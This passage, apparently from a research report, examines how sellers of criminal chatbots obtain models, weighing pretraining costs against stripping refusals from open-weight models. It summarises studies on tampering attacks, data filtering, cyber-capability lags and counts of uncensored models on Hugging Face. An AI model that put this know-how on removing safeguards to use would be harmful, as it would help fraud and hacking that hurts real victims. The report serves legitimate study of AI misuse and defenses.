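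That extra training would take about 170 GPU-hours on H100s by the formula, or less than $500 at the October rental price. Training on Llama's original 15 trillion tokens would take about 3,000 times as much computing. Collecting and cleaning the security text surely cost Cisco far more than the computing did. But Cisco could easily have afforded to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model and evidently saw no point in it.

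DarkBERT is an even closer parallel, because its developers wanted a model suited to the language of the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymizing software. Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and the security company S2W published it in 2023 to help defenders find leaked data and ransomware sites. They started from RoBERTa, which Facebook had trained on 160 gigabytes of ordinary text and released in 2019, and trained it further on about 5 gigabytes of dark-web pages. Five gigabytes is a little over a billion tokens, so a team that set out to gather criminal text ended up with about a thousandth of the amount used to train Puro-2B.

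Within months, a seller of criminal chatbots was advertising a product called DarkBERT, a name that suggested a chatbot trained on text from the dark web. The researchers' model of the same name is a RoBERTa model, which can fill in missing words and classify text but can't write replies. If customers got a working chatbot, another model must have produced its answers.

### Who could train a competitive model in secret

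A government could train a model from scratch without much difficulty. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates the electricity demand of a national training run in Brazil or Mexico. With H100s running for 150 days, the peak load is 0.41 megawatts, about what a few hundred homes use, and an ordinary industrial park can supply it. Intelligence services already have data centers and staff who are used to keeping secrets. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialized for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). But a specialized model need not be trained from scratch, and a government that had built one would be very unlikely to rent it out on a forum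 for a monthly fee, so governments matter to this question mainly as a possible source of leaks.

Large criminal groups have the money. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that the ransomware gang Conti took in at least $180 million in 2021, enough for nine projects like Arcee's. Finding people and machines is harder. The Trinity report names more than twenty authors at Arcee and Prime Intellect, the company that managed the cluster, and a third company, DatologyAI, worked on the data. Arcee had been using only 64 H100s, and its chief technology officer told Interconnects that getting a cluster of 2,048 chips took "quite a while". A gang would have to hire the staff and get the chips through a front company, and keep a couple of dozen well-paid engineers quiet for half a year.

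Smaller models are easier to train in secret. The Puro-2B paper has eleven authors, who have published their code, weights and most of their training text. The run took under 18 days and never used more than 96 cards, which together draw about 55 kilowatts at full power, roughly as much as one fast charger for electric cars. A criminal group could hide that many cards in a warehouse. The difficulty of hiding a training run is therefore a good argument against a claim to have trained something like Trinity Large, but a weak one against a claim to have trained a small, mediocre model.

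Volunteers could also pool their computers. In ordinary training, the GPUs exchange their results after every step, which requires the very fast links of a data center. In decentralized training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends out only a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. The sites average these changes and continue training. Prime Intellect used this kind of method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, with up to 14 servers running at once on three continents. The chat version performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 chat models from 2023. In 2026 another project finished Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave the run, and a blockchain recorded the contributions.

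Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the formula, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. That is progress, though training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would still take 50% more. This approach also wouldn't help a criminal much, because both projects depended on contributors with data-center GPUs. Training normally needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, so even an 8-billion-parameter model needs some 128 gigabytes before it processes any text, which a network of hijacked office computers can't easily provide. A project that recruits strangers would also be hard to keep secret, because every participant handles the weights and at least some of the training text. Prime Intellect has since built on other developers' models, using one from Alibaba for INTELLECT-2 and one from the Chinese company Zhipu for INTELLECT-3.

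### Traces of a large run

Anyone who trains a large model leaves records with other companies. The cloud provider knows who signed the contract, who paid, how many chips the customer had and for how long. Chip suppliers know who bought clusters of thousands of GPUs, and they like to advertise it. NVIDIA, for example, has published its own account of the Trinity run. A big run usually needs the provider's engineers as well. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how staff at the Swiss supercomputing center dealt with slow storage and unstable network links before Apertus could train reliably. Twelve of its authors work there.

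These records can show that a run took place, but little about its purpose. A startup training an uncensored model for criminals looks much like any other startup to the company renting out the machines, which may never see the training text. The European Union's AI Act doesn't add much, because its extra duties are for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and every run in the table is below that. Ciarfaglia and colleagues put EngGPT2 at 5.7 × 10²², less than a hundredth of the threshold.

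The providers' records are more useful after a seller has claimed to have trained a model. Few customers rent a thousand linked GPUs for weeks at a time, so an investigator with access to the records could look for a run that matches the claimed size and date. Nobody has publicly identified such a run behind a criminal chatbot. Investigators may not have looked very hard, and they could easily miss a run as small as Puro-2B's, but for a large model the lack of an identified run is evidence against the seller's claim.

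### The case for building from scratch

Legitimate companies pretrain their own models even though free ones exist, and some of their reasons would also appeal to a criminal. Ciarfaglia and colleagues want to control every step from design to deployment. Sirovatka and colleagues argue that businesses benefit from models they can own and run without relying on "opaque third-party checkpoints", meaning weights of uncertain origin. A criminal seller might say that no provider can close the account, nobody can have hidden a backdoor in the weights, and nobody can block the next version by withholding it.

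Independence from providers is the easiest of these to get without pretraining. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does later. A seller who trains from scratch has to rely on far more of someone else's machines than one who downloads a model, and is more exposed to being cut off during training.

Backdoors in existing models are a reasonable worry, because a model's weights reveal little about what its developer trained it to do. Pretraining a new model doesn't remove the danger, since the seller would have to use trillions of tokens of public text, which other people can poison. A criminal who distrusts one developer's weights can also switch to another's for free.

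The possibility that free releases will stop is the best of these reasons to have the ability to pretrain, rather than to use it now. A team that has never pretrained a model would need months to learn, as Arcee did. But universities and research institutes are among those most likely to keep releasing models, and groups like the Allen Institute and the Tsinghua team publish their methods along with the weights. If companies stopped tomorrow, a seller could start from Olmo 3 or follow the Puro-2B recipe, and would be better off than someone who had spent $20 million in 2026 on a model that was now outdated.

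Pretraining from scratch still gives a developer control over the training text. They can include every malware archive and fraud manual they can find and leave out every example of a refusal. Continued pretraining on a few billion tokens offers most of this control for much less money, as Foundation-Sec-8B shows, but the model keeps any habits and gaps it got from its original developer. At present those gaps are small enough that few people would spend millions to avoid them. The case for pretraining from scratch would be stronger if developers of open-weight models began filtering dangerous knowledge out of their training text and a few billion tokens of continued pretraining could not restore it.

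## Experiments on safeguards in open-weight models

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training text only hinders sellers if they can't put it back. Researchers have tested whether they can, but far more studies test whether trained refusals survive once others have the weights. Refusals usually don't survive, and removing them takes less time than restoring filtered knowledge.

### Refusals and knowledge

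Anyone who has a model's weights can weaken its refusals by training it further, altering its internal activity, or merging it with another model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them expensive. At present, even when a model withstands thousands of training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model at the October rental price costs about $1.4 million, or tens of thousands of times as much.

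The difference is so large because a model has to learn a vast number of separate facts and skills, most of them in pretraining, from trillions of tokens, while refusing is more like a single habit. A model trained to refuse some harmful requests also refuses others, and compliance presumably generalizes in the same way. A model that refuses to write the scammer's bank email has already learned how banks write to their customers, so further training only has to stop it from refusing.

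Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that later training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin layer on top, and a little more training brings a hidden ability back. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes attempts to remove single skills, such as programming in Perl, from open models. In one experiment, the most successful edit worked in all five repeats, but eight examples were enough to restore at least half of the lost skill each time.

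### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure budget for GPU time, but who can't pretrain a comparable model. This assumption is weaker evidence about what criminals can do than it seems, because the study excluded attackers who could pretrain such a model, since they wouldn't need OpenAI's release.

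Researchers first gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss further training to remove its refusals. The model then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its score on a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had used its latest safety methods to train gpt-oss to refuse, so weak safety training doesn't explain the result.

They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they thought severe harm was most plausible. For biology, they used specialist material and let the model practice with a web browser. The model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. On four internal tests, it scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, in practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three. It did better than most of the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and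 Alibaba in the comparison, though often by a small margin. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The cybersecurity results matter more for criminal chatbots, and they showed little benefit to a hypothetical attacker. The researchers trained the model on puzzles from hacking competitions, where a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In simulated company networks, neither model completed an attack unless the researchers gave it hints. Three other ways of improving the model added four percentage points at most.

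Removing refusals could not help on the hacking tests, because the original model never refused them. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mishandling tools, wasting time on slow commands, or giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work on long tasks, so the extra practice added little.

A criminal seller who claims that special training made a model much better at hacking is claiming to have succeeded where OpenAI mostly failed with far greater resources. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B did gain from extra training, but Cisco started from a much weaker model and tested its knowledge of security. Wallace and colleagues say a real attacker might do better than they did, because their set of puzzles was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were basic, and they didn't try more pretraining.

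OpenAI was also judging its own product. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability, the company's threshold for extra precautions, in either area. Part of the case for release was that, on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concede that this reasoning can allow a series of releases that each add only a little capability but together reach a dangerous level. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported attacking it in this way before release.

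### Models that never learned the dangerous material

OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the pretraining text for gpt-oss and used only about half of several biology collections. This made no visible difference on biology tests. With refusals removed from both models, OpenAI's o4-mini did no better than gpt-oss, although it had about twice as much biology in its pretraining text.

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, filtered more aggressively. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from random weights, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filtering. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents. For the last phase of training, a less strict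 version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The training-cost formula gives about 16,000 H100 GPU-hours for each model, or $44,000 at the October price. The models were not competitive with free ones of the same size and had not been trained as chatbots. They were good enough for the experiment because the unfiltered version scored about 50% on a standard multiple-choice test of the relevant biology, where guessing gives 25%.

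The filtered models had learned much less of the removed material. They did no better than chance on a version of the test without answer choices, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, which took around 17 hours on two data-center GPUs. The filtered models stayed well behind the unfiltered one. They withstood over ten times as much training as models with the best defenses added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid those later defenses, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

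However, 17 hours on two GPUs costs only about $100. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the text to be harder to get than the computing, since the people who compiled the biology collection and its test questions reported spending more than $200,000. Cisco used about 5 billion tokens for Foundation-Sec-8B, roughly sixteen times as much text as this attack used. At the speed of this attack, training one of the filtered models on that much text would cost roughly $1,600 in computing, but the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would restore the knowledge.

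An attacker can also supply the missing information with the question instead of training the model on it. The filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, as it would if the model could search the web. A different defense, which disrupts how a model processes harmful text, prevented this. Every defense in the study failed when the researchers combined further training with supplied passages.

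For most criminal services, the more serious limit of filtering training data is the kind of knowledge they need. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests. Other teams that filtered out toxic and harmful text sometimes got models that were easier to jailbreak. Writing a convincing scam letter takes fluent English and some idea of how companies write, which no developer would filter out. Hacking is an intermediate case, which Casper and colleagues treat as an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering might one day lead someone who wants help with biological weapons to pretrain a model, but it gives a seller of scam letters almost no reason to do so.

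### Defenses that failed outside tests

Developers would prefer a defense that they can add to a finished model, and researchers have proposed dozens. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other researchers attack the same kind of defense, it withstands several hundred at best. A defense trained against one narrow class of attack may fail against another, or against the same attack with slightly different settings.

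*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison more systematic by testing 21 open-weight models, five of them with built-in defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. It tried many variations of each kind, as a patient attacker would. A separate program scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge.

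Every model failed, with the most successful attack on each raising its score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the models were this size or smaller, but limited tests of two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model needed little tampering because it already scored 0.64 as released.

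The researchers also added seven published defenses to three models themselves. Four of the defenses changed the average result of malicious attacks on two of the models by no more than 0.04. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that they answered fewer than one in ten general-knowledge questions correctly, and the harmful answers still mostly came back. The seventh reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A published model protected by the same method had a somewhat lower worst score than the undefended original, but before any attack it answered only 18% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original.

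Some defenses worked against a deliberately weakened attack. After careful tuning, one lowered the score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same approach failed against the full attack. Such a defense might still keep someone from accidentally removing safeguards while adapting a model for ordinary business.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026) compared two recipes for refusal training and found that one preserved more refusals against some attacks, but both failed after the smallest amount of further training tested. Developers have nevertheless begun to use such techniques in real releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which treats their effectiveness against real attackers as uncertain.

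Even a perfect defense would protect only new models. Developers can't recall weights they already released, and Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month for the larger gpt-oss model alone. A seller could keep using an older, undefended model, and would consider pretraining a new one only after the older models became too weak for customers.

### What removal does to a model's answers

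If removing refusals badly damaged a model, a seller might have a reason to train one that never had them. On standard tests the damage can be very small. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes a check of six models on 1,000 exam questions before and after refusal removal. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | 66.2 |
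| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | 65.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | 72.6 |

Four of the six scores went up slightly, and with 1,000 questions most of these changes are probably due to chance. Only the largest Qwen model lost more than a fraction of a point. A random alteration of the same kind, made as a control, changed no score by more than 0.6 points.

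Removing safeguards carelessly can make a model much less capable. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost accuracy and looked only for the most compliant model, one version of Qwen3 8B agreed to almost any request, but its score on a harder exam fell from 59% to 18%. A buyer who gets a confident answer to a forbidden question from a criminal chatbot can't easily tell whether the model's safeguards were removed carefully or carelessly. Exam scores also don't reveal faults in conversation, such as the tendency to endorse users' delusions that the fellows in Anthropic's program found in many altered models.

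Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured compliance and knowledge together. They multiplied a model's accuracy on questions about potentially dangerous subjects by the share of harmful requests it complied with:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is how much the product of a model's accuracy and its compliance rate rises when somebody removes the safeguards. Suppose a small model answers 30% of the questions correctly and a large one 70%, and removing the safeguards raises both compliance rates from 10% to 90%. The gap is then 0.24 for the small model and 0.56 for the large one. The measure overstates the small model's ability, since guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The gap also widened with size in the experiments, which used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.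 A large free model without its refusals is therefore much more useful to criminals than a small model that never had any, and most sellers could afford to pretrain only a small one.

Altered models still refuse sometimes. OpenAI reduced refusals to nearly zero, but it had better methods and more patience than most people who alter models. The scores of 0.74 to 0.90 in the tests by Hossain and colleagues are consistent with occasional refusals as well as vague answers, because the score reflects both.

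Open-weight models may have few safeguards against hacking to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused in AISI's tests, but the testers got around this by asking again. These were exercises for evaluating models, and the models might well refuse more often if a request openly mentioned a real victim. Still, a seller who advertises an "uncensored" hacking assistant may be charging for something the free model already does.

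### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

A seller who builds on a free, open-weight model gets a less capable model than the best hosted ones. To measure this gap, AISI takes a new open-weight model, finds an earlier closed model that performed about as well on the same tests, and counts the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short security tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched the older Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer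 tests of that kind. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 just before the company released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20.

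By December, open-weight models had caught up with the closed models of early summer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Moonshot model released in October with an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The lag was about four months, or five counting from November, when Moonshot published the weights. Closed models had improved in the meantime. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every run they completed, although the designers had not planted a way in.

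Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of security tests that Epoch AI maintains and found GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St. Petersburg put the lag at 5 to 13 months, according to the newspaper Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). Their estimate comes from a broad study of AI and security that took about 50 authors several months, by the company's own account in SecurityLab's *ИИ в кибербезе*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lag of about a year, but for general ability rather than security tasks. Because the estimates use different tests and different models, they can't narrow the lag much beyond a range of four months to a year.

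The difference is probably smaller for a criminal than in these tests. AISI and CAISI turned off the leading closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but someone reselling access to such a model has to get past the safeguards and may lose the account. Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost roughly $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

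Pretraining a model would leave the seller much further behind closed models than modifying a free one. A seller with $100,000 would trail a developer of free models who spends $6.4 million by about 2.8 years, if hardware improves 1.49-fold and methods improve 3-fold each year. The seller would also trail closed models by the additional time that free models lag behind them. Downloading a free model and removing its refusals costs tens of dollars and leaves only the lag between free and closed models.

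## Counts of modified models on public repositories

Most sellers don't need to spend even those tens of dollars, because hobbyists already publish models with the refusals removed. They do so mainly on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. Three research teams have tried to count these models, and their totals differ by thousands, mostly because they counted different things.

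### Originals and copies

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most recent count, which covers models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 known producers had published. This gave them 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into five groups:

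| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False alarms | 5,367 |

An original is a model whose safety behavior someone deliberately changed. A compressed copy stores the weights less precisely, so it needs less memory and can run on a laptop or gaming PC.

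Each original has about 2.4 copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, since three accounts made 52% of the copies.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs didn't measure its error rate. Lin and colleagues provide a rough guide, because they tested several methods on models they had already labeled. Keyword search was right 74% of the time, and a Llama 3 model that read the descriptions was right 85% of the time. GPT-5 is much better at interpreting text than Llama 3, so 10a Labs' sorting was probably more than 85% accurate. Even if a third of the originals 10a Labs counted were mistakes, a seller would still have more than 2,300 to choose from.

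### Growth after automation

In late 2025, a developer released a free program that removes a model's refusals automatically. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The program probably doesn't explain the whole increase. According to 10a Labs, it accounted for about 55% of the originals in November 2025 and 54% in early 2026. That leaves roughly 155 a month not attributed to the program, still well above 89. Some of those may have come from the program too, since no specific tool is identified for 38% of all the originals in the study.

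The increase matters less to a criminal seller than it seems, because a service needs only one good model and plenty were available before the program existed. Automation mainly shortens the wait between the release of an open-weight model and the appearance of an uncensored version.

### Where the models come from

10a Labs traced 57% of the modified models to Western developers, 38% to Chinese developers and 1% to developers elsewhere, such as in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. It could not identify the origin of the other 4%. Meta's Llama accounts for about half of the Western group, and Alibaba's Qwen for four-fifths of the Chinese group.

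The Chinese share of new entries rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise to availability, because several of the most productive accounts still work mainly with Western models. If hobbyists alter whatever good model is free, one company stopping its release of weights won't reduce the supply much, as long as another company continues.

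10a Labs left the origin of 777 entries unresolved, or 6.3% of everything it kept, including merges and datasets. Some of these could be models that somebody pretrained, but most are copies with invented names and no information about their parent model, so they are more likely to be badly labeled than new. The known origins are also uncertain, because they come mostly from what uploaders wrote about their own models.

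The larger problem is that the definition excludes uncensored models pretrained from scratch. 10a Labs looked for models whose safety behavior someone had changed, and a model that never learned to refuse has no such behavior to change. If such a model was on Hugging Face, GPT-5 would have correctly left it out.

### Why other studies got different totals

Lin and colleagues used a broader definition that includes models that were never trained to refuse. They collected 17,104 candidates up to July 2025 and built a network linking each model to the models and datasets it came from. They labeled 2,436 models and 171 datasets as censored or uncensored, then trained a classifier to infer the labels of the rest from their descriptions and their neighbors in the network. For example, if a model's description doesn't mention refusals but its developer trained it on a dataset known to be full of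 harmful answers, the classifier can still label it as probably uncensored.

The classifier found 11,598 uncensored models. It was right about 99% of the time on the labeled models, but these were fairly easy cases, because the uncensored examples came from a directory of such models or carried an "uncensored" tag, and the censored ones mostly came from established organizations. It still made some odd mistakes, such as counting Meta's Llama 3.2 1B as uncensored. That model has been through safety training but has a warning in its description.

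The researchers also tested 84 of the models labeled uncensored on 55 harmful requests. On average, these models answered 69% of the requests without a standard refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 censored models. This is a much better check than the one 10a Labs made, though 84 is a small sample of 11,598.

Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are unmodified releases from Mistral or EleutherAI. One of them, GPT-J, is an uncensored model trained from scratch, but a research group made it, and anyone can download it for free. Sellers who want a model that never had safety training can therefore get one without pretraining their own.

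Lin and colleagues also found 562 models for which developers had named a specific training method. Developers reported using cheap methods that adjust only a small part of a model for 523 of these, adjusting all of an existing model's weights for 27, and simply "training" for 12. The paper doesn't establish whether those 12 started from random weights. Even if they all did, they would be about one in a thousand of the models on the list.

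The third count, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, relies on keywords and automatic filters. It found 8,608 model repositories (pages that each normally hold one model) from 1,303 accounts, up to September 9, 2025. The keywords included "roleplay", which also brings in models meant for interactive fiction, and the filters kept doubtful cases. The three studies compare like this:

| Study | Period | Total | Copies for home computers | What widens the count |
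|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 | Models nobody taught to refuse |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 | At least 4,609 | Role-play models and doubtful cases |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 | 8,164 | Datasets |

Most of the disagreement comes from copies. Without them, Lin and colleagues count about 2,950 models and 10a Labs counts about 4,000 originals and merges, a reasonable difference for studies with different definitions and end dates. By coincidence, the originals and copies in the 10a Labs study add up to 11,635, almost exactly the total Lin and colleagues found. The two lists can't be the same, because one starts in 2022 and includes ordinary base models, while the other continues through the months when production was fastest.

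None of these totals measure use. The models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, slightly more than the 38 million for one ordinary Qwen model. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same model many times. Models from twenty accounts made up nearly 86% of the downloads, so most of the other models probably have very few users.

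### How uncensored the models are

10a Labs cites the same study's finding that uncensored models comply with 74.1% of unsafe requests. That figure comes from the preprint and is an average for 20 tested models, not for all 8,608. The journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published in October 2025, gives 80.0%.

In the preprint, the share of requests that the altered models answered ranged from 35% to 96%. One of the five unaltered models, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's answers, complied with 41%, more than the least compliant altered model. Model size made no clear difference to compliance. The selection favored large, recent models and included none with fewer than 14 billion parameters, although the most common size in the full collection was about 8 billion. The typical model on the site may therefore be more or less compliant than these 20.

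For a seller this is a minor inconvenience. Trying several free models and keeping the best one takes a few hours.

### Software built on the models

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37% of these. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs account for 16% each, and the rest include sexual role-play and coding tools. The researchers classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content that can be produced only without safeguards. They classed the other 75% as ambiguous.

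The cybersecurity tools and malware generators are mostly ordinary programs built around other people's model weights. Their developers make them malicious through instructions to the model, connections to hacking software and the design of the interface, without changing the model any further. One family of altered models is used in 30% of all the applications, mainly because it is easy to install. The number of new applications began to increase in mid-2025, months before the automatic removal program was released. Developers seem to choose a model for convenience, and those who do are very unlikely to pretrain their own.

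The 25% figure is less certain than the number of applications. In their own search of GitHub, Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 1,045 repositories by hand. The reviewers found 229 applications that used uncensored models and classed only 14 (6%) as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. The gap may come from the later date, the different search or a stricter definition of malicious. Without a human check of the 411, nobody can tell how much of the gap is error. Many of the applications are small personal projects. The full set has about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of likes, or an average of seven per application.

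Companies with money, like hobbyists, modify existing models instead of training new ones. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that offers 144 models and wanted its own uncensored one. The service paid an independent developer to alter a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Pretraining a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $4 million at the October rental price. Other people have since published 73 copies of the altered model, so the service's competitors can use it too.

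### Repository rules and removals

Hugging Face bans content designed to break into computer systems and content that generates malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which reproduces the clause, lists both as "subject to immediate action". But a model that has lost its refusals answers questions about cooking and malware equally readily, and the rule doesn't establish whether anyone designed it for crime.

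Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*, looked at how the company applies the rule. In July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models that other accounts openly advertised for cyberattacks also stayed up, including one whose creators said they had tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only one model.

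Part of the explanation may be that Hugging Face waits for complaints. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a button for reporting content, and Lin and colleagues found that moderation depends on such reports. They also found a "Not For All Audiences" label on 16.5% of the uncensored models they studied and took it as a sign that moderators had flagged those models. The label is weak evidence of enforcement, however, because the newsletter describes it as a way to spare users violent or sexual content they didn't ask for.

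GitHub's narrower rule bans code that directly supports attacks or malware campaigns that are causing harm, unless the code also has a legitimate use (a "dual-use purpose"). Developers of hacking assistants can nearly always claim such a use, because security testers use the same tools as attackers.

People who work in the field disagree about whether Hugging Face should remove more modified models. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. The developer of one removal program replied that it only turns a model into "an answering machine". Woodward's distinction matters most for unskilled buyers, because someone who runs a paid service can presumably use an automatic removal program.

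Removing a model also leaves other people's copies online. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three biggest copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had published. 10a Labs reports that other copies of these models remain elsewhere, but doesn't say how many or establish whether Hugging Face or the owner took the account down.

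Image models have followed the same pattern. Users uploaded more than 5,000 models that imitate real people to Hugging Face after another platform banned them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Stricter enforcement would make uncensored language models harder to find, especially if it targeted the few accounts that make most of the copies. But a seller needs only one model file, and enforcement could not remove the files already on people's computers.

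### What the free supply implies about sellers

Free uncensored models remove the most obvious reason to pretrain one. A seller who pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model would be competing with thousands of free models, many at least that large. Customers can also use the free models themselves. Lin and colleagues found 32 posts on three underground forums that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty posts advertised applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to set up a free model instead of paying for a criminal chatbot.

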